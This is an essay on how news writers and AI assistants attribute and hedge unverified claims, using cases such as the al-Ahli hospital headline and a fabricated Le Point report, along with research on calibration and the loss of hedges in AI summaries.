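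If someone had asked an assistant on the first evening who the attacker was, it should have said that police had arrested a 17-year-old born in Cardiff. It should not have repeated the rumoured name, even with a warning. If the user had asked about the name directly, it should have said, "I can't find any police statement or reliable report that supports that name. Police have arrested a 17-year-old born in Cardiff but haven't named him. Courts in England often protect the identity of defendants under 18." Once police had said the name was wrong, the assistant should have started with that.

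A user might instead ask for a social media post announcing the name. The assistant should decline to write it, because the post would spread the rumour to people who may not have heard it.

The best objection is that official silence helped the rumour spread. People who suspected a cover-up could also take an assistant's caution as further proof of one. British police chiefs seem to have accepted part of this argument, since in 2025 they issued guidance encouraging forces to release the nationality and ethnicity of suspects in high-profile cases. But this is a reason to publish confirmed facts sooner, not to repeat a guess. An assistant can help by including every relevant fact that police have released and explaining why the name is missing. If the rumoured name had turned out to be right, users would have got it a few days late, which would have done little harm because they could have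 done almost nothing useful with it.

Libel law would have been a poor guide here. The false name apparently belonged to nobody involved, so there was no obvious person who could sue, and the people in danger were Muslims and asylum seekers in general.

### A rumoured evacuation order

Suppose a woman in a town near a front line writes at 4:30 p.m., "My neighbour says the army has told everyone east of the river to leave by six. Is that true?" The assistant finds several posts repeating the claim, but nothing from the army or the town council.

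Waiting for confirmation could kill her if the order is genuine. Suppose that staying after a genuine order is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary trip on a safe road. Leaving is then better on average if the chance that the order is genuine is above 2%. If shelling makes the trip 20 times as bad, that threshold rises to 40%. So the decision may depend more on the road than on the rumour, and she may know more about the road than the assistant does.

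The assistant should tell her which official channels it checked and when, and that an order could exist without appearing on any of them. It should give her the fastest way to check, such as the civil defence phone line, and suggest that she pack, fill the car and find out whether the road is open while she waits. These steps do little harm if the rumour is false. If she can already see fire or hear shells landing closer, she shouldn't wait for confirmation of an order.

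The assistant should also mention the rumoured evacuation order to a neighbour who only asks, "Is it safe here tonight?" It shouldn't volunteer a rumoured suspect's name in the same way, but if it leaves out a possible evacuation order, the neighbour could lose the only ninety minutes available to leave.

The most serious objection to repeating an unconfirmed evacuation order is that an enemy could have planted it to empty the town or fill a road with civilians. An assistant that mentioned the order to everyone who asked would help the enemy, and thousands of people might act on the same answer at once. Even a real warning system can cause confusion. During the Los Angeles wildfires in January 2025, officials accidentally sent an evacuation warning meant for one area to phones across a county of about ten million people.

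The risk that an enemy planted the evacuation order is a good reason for the assistant not to write "The army has ordered an evacuation" or recommend a route it hasn't checked. It is a weaker reason to say nothing about the order, because the neighbours are already passing it on, and an enemy who planted it would benefit if nobody told residents how to check it. If the assistant finds a warning that the road is under fire, it should give that warning before discussing the order.

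## What attribution tells the reader and how it can mislead

An assistant that mentions the rumoured evacuation order has to say where the rumour comes from, for example "Several residents have posted that the army has told everyone to leave." That sentence is true if residents posted it, whether or not the army gave the order. In general, "officials say that *p*" can be true when *p* is false. This makes attribution useful when nobody has been able to check *p*, but also easy to misuse.

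Marsili (2024) argues in *The definition of assertion* that a speaker asserts something only by explicitly presenting it as true and so becoming committed to its truth. On this definition, a newspaper that prints "Officials say that Israel bombed the hospital" asserts only that officials said so. The newspaper was wrong if they didn't say it, but if they did and Israel didn't bomb the hospital, the officials were wrong.

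Readers usually take more from an attributed claim than the fact that the source made it. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how speakers convey things they don't assert. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant and having adequate evidence, and they draw conclusions from that assumption. Grice called what a speaker conveys this way a conversational implicature. When editors put an official's accusation at the top of a website, readers can reasonably conclude that the editors think it is probably true, since they would have little reason to lead with an accusation they doubted.

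A speaker can cancel an implicature by denying that they meant it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who adds that he doesn't mean to imply any doubt that he is seeing something red. A newspaper does much the same when it adds "We have not been able to verify this", but this only works for readers who reach that sentence.

### The al-Ahli headline

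On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion killed many people sheltering in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. It happened at 6:59 p.m., just before noon in New York. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) uses archived copies of the New York Times website to reconstruct what its readers saw that afternoon.

| New York time | Main headline | What else changed |
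|---|---|---|
| 2:09 p.m. | "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" | First version found, with a toll of at least 200 |
| 2:25 p.m. | The same, now across the full width of the page | A second headline raises the toll to 500 and calls the event an "attack" |
| 3:44 p.m. | "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Israel's call for caution appears |
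| 4:01 p.m. | "At Least 500 Dead in Strike on Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | Israel's account of a misfired Palestinian rocket appears |
| 4:28 p.m. | "Hundreds Dead in Blast at Gaza Hospital, Palestinians Say" | The second headline reports that each side blames the other |

All five headlines carried an attribution, and the first was accurate in the narrow sense that Palestinian officials did say it. But a bullet point underneath referred to "the deadly strike on the hospital" without attribution, and it was still there at 4:01. The Times was therefore stating as fact that there had been a strike.

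Some of the paper's journalists saw the problem at the time. In internal messages obtained by Vanity Fair, a junior reporter in Jerusalem recommended hedging, and a senior editor replied, "We're attributing." An editor on the international desk objected that putting the attribution at the end wouldn't protect the paper if the claim was wrong.

On 23 October the Times published an editors' note that largely agreed with the international editor. The editors pointed out that the first reports had attributed the accusation, but conceded that the reports relied too heavily on Hamas's claims and didn't make clear that the paper couldn't immediately verify them. They wrote that this gave readers "an incorrect impression about what was known". The editors stood by the attribution itself but apologised for what the reports had implied, in Grice's sense.

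MPR News' *News outlets backtrack on Gaza blast after relying on Hamas* reports that Reuters also called the explosion an Israeli air strike, citing Gaza officials. The BBC made a different mistake when its correspondent Jon Donnison told viewers that it was hard to see what else the explosion could be. This was his own reasoning, not a claim he attributed to anyone, and the BBC later said he had been wrong to speculate.

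Poynter (2023) quotes Yascha Mounk of The Atlantic, who blamed the coverage for consequences including mass protests, attacks on embassies and a cancelled meeting between the king of Jordan and President Biden. It is hard to know how much the Western headlines contributed. Egypt and Saudi Arabia also publicly blamed Israel that day, and many of the protesters had probably heard the accusation from other sources.

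### What investigators later found

Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded in November that the explosion came from an apparent rocket of a type that Palestinian armed groups commonly use. It considered a large air-dropped bomb highly unlikely because the crater was much too small, about 90 centimetres long and at most 40 centimetres deep. A video also recorded the sound of a munition with a motor, followed by a large fireball consistent with burning rocket fuel. Human Rights Watch couldn't determine who launched the rocket, because its researchers couldn't visit the site and no pictures of fragments were public. A witness said Gaza interior ministry staff had collected all the shrapnel. A Hamas official said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water", though substantial parts of a munition normally survive.

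AP reached a similar conclusion, but had to discard its best-known piece of evidence. Its first analysis relied heavily on Al Jazeera footage of a projectile breaking up in the air seconds before the explosion. Hours after publication, an analyst pointed to a second video, filmed from an Israeli beach town, that showed the projectile much farther from the hospital. Biesecker explains in *New AP analysis of last month's deadly Gaza hospital explosion* that the projectile came from Israel and its remnants fell there. AP still thought a stray rocket from Gaza was the most likely cause, because of other videos of rocket launches and the modest damage at the site.

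An Israeli military spokesman showed a still from the same footage on CNN and the BBC as proof that a Palestinian rocket had misfired. Forensic Architecture's *Israeli Disinformation* used two camera angles to place the mid-air explosion 5 kilometres up and 5.7 kilometres from the hospital. The hospital explosion came 8 seconds later, but debris would have needed about 31 seconds to reach the ground. The projectile was probably an Israeli interceptor. So "Israel says the video shows a misfired rocket" was another accurate attribution of a claim that was probably false.

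Forensic Architecture also argues that all 17 rockets visible in the Palestinian salvo had used up their fuel in flight, so they couldn't have caused a large fuel fire at the hospital. This is the strongest objection to the misfire account, but it covers only the rockets visible in the footage, and AP counted "at least" 17. Forensic Architecture calls the cause inconclusive.

The number of deaths is less certain than the cause. The health ministry first announced at least 200, then 500, then 471; the director of the hospital that received the victims said about 250; and US intelligence put the total "at the low end" of 100 to 300, according to VOA. Human Rights Watch couldn't corroborate the figure of 471 and thought it out of proportion to the visible damage. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, gives a range of 63 to 471. It still listed the incident as contested in October 2025,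 but noted that most investigations pointed to a Palestinian rocket.

So "Israeli strike" was probably wrong, "hundreds" may have been right, and the same three words, "Palestinian officials say", covered both.

### What a good attribution contains

To judge how much weight to give a claim, a reader needs to know who made it, how they could know, what interest they have, when they said it, and whether the writer checked it. The Times headline gave only the first of these, and not very precisely. "Palestinian officials" could mean the health ministry in Gaza, Hamas's political leaders or their rivals in the West Bank. By 3:44 p.m. the rest of the page had improved, but the attribution had become the vaguer "Palestinians", which could just as well mean witnesses.

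The most important question here is how the ministry could know what it claimed. Its staff could count bodies at the hospitals, even if their first count was poor, but they had no comparable way of knowing within two hours who had fired the munition. A single attribution for both the death toll and the accusation gives the accusation some of the authority that a health ministry has on deaths.

A reader who sees only the words "health ministry" may picture a neutral public body, although anyone following the war would have known that the source had an interest, since Hamas governed Gaza and was fighting Israel. Attribution should also include the time of the claim, because the reported toll rose from 200 to 500 within minutes and fell to 471 the next day. An AI assistant needs to include the time even more than a newspaper does, since someone may ask about the explosion years later and the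 search may return an article from the first hour.

The Times regretted leaving out the last part. An assistant also has to make clear who did the checking, so an answer may need both "The Times said it could not verify the figure" and "I found no independent count".

The Associated Press also tells reporters to put the attribution just before or after the information, in the same sentence, and to repeat it when they give further details from the same source, unless the source is already perfectly clear. This rule is particularly useful for AI answers, which often consist of bullet points, because a user may copy one bullet into a message without the attribution two bullets above it.

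With all five parts, the first report might have read: "An explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City has killed many people. Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government, said on Tuesday evening that at least 200 had died and blamed an Israeli air strike. It has not said how it knows who was responsible. Israel, which is at war with Hamas, says it is checking. We have not confirmed the toll or the cause."

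The Times could have written "Hundreds Reported Dead in Gaza Hospital Explosion; Cause Unconfirmed," which is about as long as the headline it used. The accusation against Israel was also important news, since governments were already reacting to it, but it could have gone in the line underneath, with the name of the ministry that made it.

### "Said", "claimed" and "admitted"

The verb in an attribution can imply that the writer accepts the claim as true. "The army said it shelled the clinic" leaves open whether it did, while "The army admitted it shelled the clinic" presents the shelling as a fact the army would have preferred to hide. "Confirmed", "revealed" and "pointed out" also commit the writer to the truth of the statement. If an assistant changes a ministry's "said" to "confirmed" while shortening an article, it adds its own claim that the statement is true, and the reader has no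 way to notice.

"Claimed" suggests doubt. A critic on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2023) wanted the Times headline to use it instead of "say" and to omit "Israeli". Omitting "Israeli" would have improved the headline. Changing the verb is less helpful, because readers would learn that the writer is suspicious but not why. It would also be unfair unless the writer used "claimed" for both sides. The Israeli military was wrong about the Al Jazeera footage, and in 2022 it first denied that one of its soldiers had shot the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, then found that one probably had. Readers learn more when the writer uses "said" for both sides and then reports what is known about each side's record.

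The critic also assumed that Hamas had made up the accusation for propaganda. It may have, but Human Rights Watch describes heavy Israeli attacks on the surrounding neighbourhoods that evening, so people at the hospital could easily have blamed Israel in good faith. A writer should call a false statement a lie only if there is evidence that the speaker knew it was false.

Nouns can imply an accusation too. Pompilio and Wittes (2023), in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*, point out that the UN secretary-general condemned a "strike" on the hospital without naming anyone, and the World Health Organization condemned an "attack". Both words suggest that someone targeted the hospital. The Red Cross avoided them, though it wrongly described the hospital as destroyed. "Explosion" was the better word that evening because it fit every account of the cause.

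"Explosion" isn't always the better word. Once investigators had established that missiles hit the school compound in Minab, "an explosion at a school" would have hidden the fact that somebody fired them. Attribution can also understate what is known. "Iran says a school was damaged" makes damage that anyone can see in satellite pictures sound like an allegation, so an assistant that attributes every claim as a precaution will make well-established facts look doubtful.

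### "Hamas-run health ministry"

Many news organisations put "Hamas-run" in front of "health ministry" when they report deaths in Gaza. The case for the label is that it is true and tells readers about an interest they may not know of. MPR News criticises AP for citing only the "Health Ministry" in its al-Ahli headline. It points out that Hamas governs Gaza, that the US and the EU consider it a terrorist organisation, and that a Hamas spokesman had denied that its fighters killed civilians at a music festival, although survivors saw them do it. The al-Ahli case also supports the label, because the ministry's accusation was probably wrong and its toll may have been much too high.

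The argument against the label is that readers may take it as a reason to disbelieve every figure the ministry publishes, although some have held up well when checked. In the 2014 Gaza war, the ministry counted 2,310 dead and the UN 2,251. Airwars searched posts by relatives and friends for victims of the al-Ahli explosion, and matched at least 16 of the people it found to names on a list the ministry published on 26 October 2023. Those matches are decent evidence that the list contains real people who died, but they can't show that 471 people died at the hospital.

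Critics also object that the label is one-sided. Reporters seldom describe Israel's defence ministry by its minister's party, although the ministry has just as strong an interest in who gets the blame. The objection is partly right, because an answer that mentions one side's interest should also mention the other's. But Hamas's control of Gaza's health ministry needs more explanation, because it is less obvious to a foreign reader than the Israeli government's control of its own army.

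An assistant could reasonably write "Gaza's health ministry, part of the Hamas-run government" once, where it first cites the ministry, and then discuss the particular claim. The label is quite useful for judging an accusation against Israel, but for a list of names, ages and identity numbers, it matters more whether anyone has checked the list and what they found.

### How AI answers get attribution wrong

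Suppose an assistant writes "An Israeli strike killed 471 people at al-Ahli hospital" and links to an article that attributes the claim to the health ministry. The assistant has stated the claim as fact, and the link doesn't fix this, because a reader who doesn't open it won't learn that the ministry was the source.

Sometimes the cited page doesn't contain the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected overviews for trending US searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They had an AI model split the overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compare each one with the text of the pages Google cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, at least one contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

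These figures are closer to an upper limit than a best estimate, because the researchers couldn't read cited posts on social media and video sites. If all those posts supported the claims they were cited for, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed before the researchers read them. About 6% of claims about politics were unsupported, a lower share than average. An unsupported claim may still be true, but its citation gives the reader no reason to believe it.

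However, the study probably misses errors like the al-Ahli one. Its rules required each extracted claim to be about the world and not about a source, so it didn't measure how often an overview dropped "officials say" from a claim the page had attributed. A checker that finds the words "Israeli strike" in the cited article could easily mark the overview's sentence as supported.

Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so choosing better sources wouldn't solve the problem. In medicine, unsupported claims can have immediate consequences. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes an overview that told a woman to keep a child awake, an instruction that appeared on none of the cited pages. The researchers could score only about half of the 24,060 statements in that study's overviews against a cited source.

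The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* has examples of several other errors, which its evaluators found in answers from 2025:

- **The outlet is named but not linked.** Gemini attributed several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News. None of its five links led to CBC, and CBC's evaluators couldn't find the statements in their own coverage, apart from interviews with experts.
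- **The outlet is linked but didn't say it.** Perplexity wrote that the German news site Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal". The cited page contained no such description.
- **The wrong outlet gets the credit.** Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, though the Belgian broadcaster had taken nearly all of its text from news agencies.
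- **The source's interest is missing.** Asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. It left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay.

The first two are false statements about what a news organisation published, so the usual defence of attribution, that the source really said it, doesn't apply. They can also harm the outlet, which gets blamed for an opinion it never expressed.

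RTBF published the death toll, but crediting RTBF for a news agency's report can mislead. If another answer credits the same report to a French newspaper, a reader will count two sources where there is one. Writing "the news agency AFP, in a report carried by RTBF" would prevent this. Naming whoever counted the dead would be better still, because AFP presumably got the figure from someone else.

### A report that Le Point never published

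In July 2026, researchers testing chatbots on false stories spread by foreign governments asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers given medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* quotes the start of the answer: "The claim comes from a report by French magazine Le Point in 2025."

Le Point had published no such report. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread the video. In the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", Meta AI added that it hadn't "yet" found official French or Ukrainian confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. It repeated the caution at the end.

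The attribution did more damage than an unsourced claim would have. A reader might have doubted a story about 20,000 soldiers with no source, but Le Point is a well-known magazine with editors and a reputation to lose, and the people who made the video were presumably counting on readers to trust it.

The caveat was true, but it didn't address the main question, which was whether Le Point had published the story. Governments often fail to confirm accurate reports, so a reader could accept the caveat and still believe that a serious magazine had uncovered a scandal. The word "yet" even suggests that confirmation might be coming. An assistant with web search could have looked for the story on the magazine's own site.

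The caveat's position made things worse. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted they help much if people have to scroll past repetitions of the falsehood first. The Times at least attached its attribution to the headline.

If its search had turned up a reliable fact-check, Meta AI could have answered, "No. Le Point never published that report. The story comes from a fake video made to look like the magazine's work. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread the video." The answer should end with a link to the fact-check and the name of the organisation that did it.

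If it had found only the video and the sites repeating its claim, it couldn't honestly have been so definite. It could still have written: "I found no evidence for this. A video with Le Point's name on it makes the claim, but I couldn't find the story on the magazine's website, and the sites I found repeating it are pro-Russian or belong to Russian state media. I also found no official French or Ukrainian statement supporting it." This version raises doubt about the source before the reader has any reason to trust it, and mentions the missing official confirmation last, as a minor point.

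## How uncertainty is put into words

Meta AI's caveat about the supposed Le Point report was accurate, but it gave readers little idea how likely the story was to be true. "We have found no confirmation" could describe either a rumour that is almost certainly false or a massacre that reporters will confirm by the evening. Intelligence analysts and UN investigators also have to describe things they can't prove, and their vocabularies convey some of the information that standard newsroom phrases leave out.

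### Newsroom formulas

"We could not independently verify the claim" describes only the outlet's own attempt to check. The sentence is more useful when the writer explains why. "The army isn't letting reporters into the town" and "two of the three witnesses changed their accounts" should affect a reader's view of the claim very differently.

"Reportedly" means that somebody has reported the claim, but the reader doesn't learn who, or whether the writer tried to check it. "Allegedly" adds only that the claim is an accusation. In British newspapers, "it is understood that" often means that an official spoke to the reporter on condition of anonymity, which few readers would guess.

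None of these formulas gives a probability. Editors have a decent reason for leaving it out, since they usually have no basis for printing that an air strike was 70% likely.

### ICD 203 and its percentages

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office that wrote it, had odds of about 65 to 35 in mind. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its major product lines as an experiment in January 1976.

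The present rule is in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as ICD 203. When they state a probability, they have to use one of these terms:

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
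| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A former analyst complains in The Cipher Brief that very few of the thousands of assessments he worked on used this scale, and that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The second complaint is fair at the ends of the scale, where the bands are narrow, but "likely" covers 25 points. More fundamentally, the scale only helps readers who have it in front of them.

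### "Reasonable grounds to believe"

UN commissions of inquiry usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. They generally take this to mean that reliable information, consistent with other material, would lead an ordinarily prudent person to conclude that it did. This standard is lower than the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial because a commission can't imprison anyone and often wants to establish whether prosecutors should investigate further.

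The standard is a threshold, so the same phrase can describe evidence that barely passes it and evidence that leaves almost no doubt. Investigators sometimes add a higher standard to show the difference. In March 2024 Pramila Patten, the UN envoy on sexual violence in conflict, reported reasonable grounds to believe that rapes took place during the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. She reported "clear and convincing information" that some of the hostages in Gaza were subjected to sexual violence. A summary that said the UN "found" both would lose this distinction.

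| | Newsroom formula | ICD 203 term | UN standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "We could not independently verify the claim" | "Very likely" | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |
| What it describes | The outlet's attempt to check | The probability of the event | Whether the evidence passed a threshold |
| What the reader still doesn't know | How probable the claim is | How good the evidence is | How far above the threshold the evidence was |

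### Why likelihood and confidence belong in separate sentences

ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. Likelihood refers to the event, while confidence refers to the basis for the judgement, which includes the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and how well the analyst understands the topic.

Suppose one ministry has announced ten strikes and another has announced 1,000, and 70% of each ministry's announcements proved true. With no other information, an analyst might give the next announcement from either ministry a 70% chance of being true. One false announcement would lower the first ministry's record to 64% but leave the second's at almost exactly 70%. The analyst should therefore have much less confidence in the estimate for the first ministry, even though the likelihood is the same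 for both.

This difference can help readers decide whether to wait for a better estimate. Evidence that arrives in the next few hours may change a low-confidence estimate, but waiting is pointless when an analyst is highly confident that the chance is about even, as with a coin that nobody has tossed yet.

Putting likelihood and confidence in the same sentence causes confusion. In January 2025 a CIA spokesperson said the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin of the COVID-19 pandemic was more likely than a natural one. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the CIA thought a research-related origin unlikely, when it had said the opposite and added that its evidence was weak.

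NIU, the US National Intelligence University, points out that ICD 203 didn't define the confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently. An assistant would do better to describe the evidence than to copy the labels: "The strike probably happened. That estimate is based on one message from the ministry, and a report from anyone in the town could change it."

### Scoring a hundred "very likely" statements

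A probability term also makes a writer's record measurable. Nobody can score "reportedly", because it commits the writer to no particular probability.

Suppose an assistant calls 100 separate claims "very likely", and 60 prove true. ICD 203 defines "very likely" as 80 to 95%, so between 80 and 95 of the claims should have been true. If the middle of that range, 87.5%, is taken as the stated probability, the calibration error is 87.5 − 60 = 27.5 percentage points. When an assistant uses several terms, researchers usually calculate this gap for each term and average the gaps, giving more weight to terms it uses more often.

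The Brier score averages the error on each claim, calculated as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

- **Each of the 60 true claims** adds (0.875 − 1)² = 0.016.
- **Each of the 40 false claims** adds (0.875 − 0)² = 0.766.
- **The average** is (60 × 0.016 + 40 × 0.766) / 100 = 0.316.

Putting every claim at 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the assistant did by saying "very likely". If the claims were independent, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because a true rate of 80% would produce 60 or fewer true claims out of 100 less than once in 10,000 tries. With only ten claims, six or fewer would be true about 12% of the time, so a small sample can't support much criticism.

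Good calibration isn't enough either. An assistant that put all 100 claims at 60% would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would only improve to 0.24, and a reader couldn't tell which claims to believe. Suppose a better assistant put 50 of the claims at 96% and the other 50 at 24%, and 48 of the first group and 12 of the second proved true. It would also be perfectly calibrated, and its score would be 0.11.

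In war news many claims are never settled, and the ones a developer can score are probably the easier ones.

### The model's uncertainty and the evidence's

An AI model has to report uncertainty about its own knowledge as well as uncertainty in the public evidence. Reporters face both kinds too, but they can usually tell whether they have forgotten something or nobody knows it.

A model can be unsure even when the evidence is clear. Human Rights Watch published the size of the crater at al-Ahli hospital, but a model answering without a search may not recall whether it was 90 centimetres or 9 metres across. Writing "The size of the crater is unclear" would wrongly imply that the evidence is lacking. The model should write "I don't remember the figure" or, better, look it up.

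Repeated early reports can also make a model overconfident. Many articles from the first hours called the al-Ahli hospital explosion an Israeli strike, so a model trained on them might confidently name Israel every time someone asks who was responsible. Later investigations mostly pointed to a Palestinian rocket.

Most experiments on hedging measure only the model's own confidence. Researchers usually ask the same question many times and count how often the new answers contradict the original. If two of ten do, they estimate the model's internal confidence in that answer at 80%. This measures how consistently the model would repeat itself, which is a reasonable test of memory but gives little evidence of whether anyone has confirmed a news event such as an air strike.

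A few projects measure conflict in the evidence instead. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against every source document. Older methods pass a claim if any document supports it, even when another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* flags such a claim unless its wording covers both positions.

On 100 questions whose sources disagreed, 51% to 54% of the claims from three models clashed with at least one source while agreeing with another. Asking for a balanced answer barely helped. The share for GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and a stronger version of the instruction raised the share for one model. A claim that clashes with a source isn't always wrong, because that source may be bad, but the models weren't adjusting their wording much to the disagreement.

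*EvidentialRAG* (2026) describes a system that calculates how much the retrieved sources conflict. It answers directly when they agree, explains the disagreement when it matters, and declines to answer when the evidence is too weak. This is close to what a good editor would want. However, the system adapts a formula whose standard version assumes independent sources, so ten copies of a ministry's message could count as agreement.

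### Whether models' words match their internal confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently, so that users could learn how much confidence the word indicates. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested for this consistency in 13 models, using 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged each model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it.

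The average confidence levels were close together. Within a set of questions, their standard deviation was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, even though confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from zero to 100%. The meanings of hedges also varied by subject. Predicting GPT-5's confidence from its hedges gave an average error of 11 percentage points on the same kind of question and 26 points on other kinds.

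Most models seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but this was partly because they distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones. When the researchers left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So with some of these models, users can infer from a hedge that the model is less sure, but they can learn little more from whether it chose "possibly" or "probably".

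Prompting has had modest results. *MetaFaith* (2025) introduced prompts that encourage a model to reflect on its own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the models' hedges became even harder to tell apart.

Training works better. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models for giving confidence scores that matched their internal confidence. They gave good answers extra weight when the model also judged correctly how well its scores matched. Another model then turned the scores into hedges. The researchers compared this method with the MetaFaith prompt and with *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), which trains models on answers with hedges already inserted. In this comparison, a score of 1 means a perfect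 match.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: match | Llama: correct answers | Qwen3 8B: match | Qwen: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Training on hedged answers | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| New training, with hedges in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Even with the MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. Models with eight billion parameters, tiny by current standards, beat both after training on only 2,000 examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have since had successors.

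The trained Llama model became better at reporting its confidence, but it still got 59% of the questions wrong. Its Brier score, which compares internal confidence with the truth, was 0.26, better than the original 0.33 but worse than the 0.20 from ordinary reinforcement learning without the extra weighting. A developer that optimises only for sincerity can therefore give up some accuracy about the world. All these tests used questions with known answers, so they don't show how the models would describe an event whose facts are still unsettled.

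### How hedges disappear in summaries

When an assistant summarises an article, the writer has usually chosen the hedges already, and the assistant mainly has to keep them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain.

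Between 38% and 64% of plain paraphrases of the scientific sentences changed the level of certainty. When the researchers asked for the style of a New York Times report, the share rose to 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, which tended to write that scientists had "discovered" something. Across the rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

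The changes can also accumulate. Claude Haiku 4.5 had increased the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase of the medical sentences, and in 40% after five. News often passes through several rewrites too, from an agency to a newspaper to an AI summary.

These percentages depend on a fairly subjective judgement about which text sounds more certain. The 129 people who checked a sample often disagreed, though the judging model's ratings matched their average better than a typical individual's did. Human writers also drop hedges, and earlier studies that Belem and colleagues cite found that media coverage inflated about 30% of scientific findings.

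*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles by professionals and by AI models. The professionals' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalised conclusions. The odds of such conclusions were almost five times as high in summaries by three models that are now old (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) as in the professionals' summaries.

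Doctors' notes are a stricter test because a hedge such as "possible pneumonia" can determine the treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models summarise the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. When a model kept the medical finding, it kept the original level of certainty 34% to 46% of the time. It removed the qualifying words and stated the finding as definite in 38% to 45% of cases, and added doubt in about 1% to 2%.

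Telling the models to preserve hedges raised the best result to 63%. The figures are rough, because software did the marking and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the marked expressions were firm denials such as "no pneumonia", not hedges. But the errors leaned so heavily towards false certainty that the tendency is hard to dismiss.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the models' main problem. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the right one of five levels 78% of the time. An assistant could therefore check its draft against the source before answering. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has a checklist that would suit this, with questions such as whether the summary omits "may" or "suggests" or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact.

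### What readers make of a hedge

Even when a hedge is kept, readers may not interpret it as intended. Researchers have averaged people's interpretations of 35 common expressions, from "impossible" to "definite", and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* used those averages to choose its hedges. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a larger collection of hedges with human ratings. Averages are useful for training, but they don't show how much interpretations vary from person to person, as Kent found they did among his own colleagues.

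Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, based definitions of probability terms such as "very likely" on how people already understood them. Readers understood the resulting terms better than the official ones. Experiments with the UN climate panel's reports have also found that people come closer to the intended meaning when the number appears beside the word. An assistant with a basis for an estimate should therefore include the number at least once, as in "very likely (80–95%)". Without that basis, it should omit the number, which would make a guess look like a measurement.

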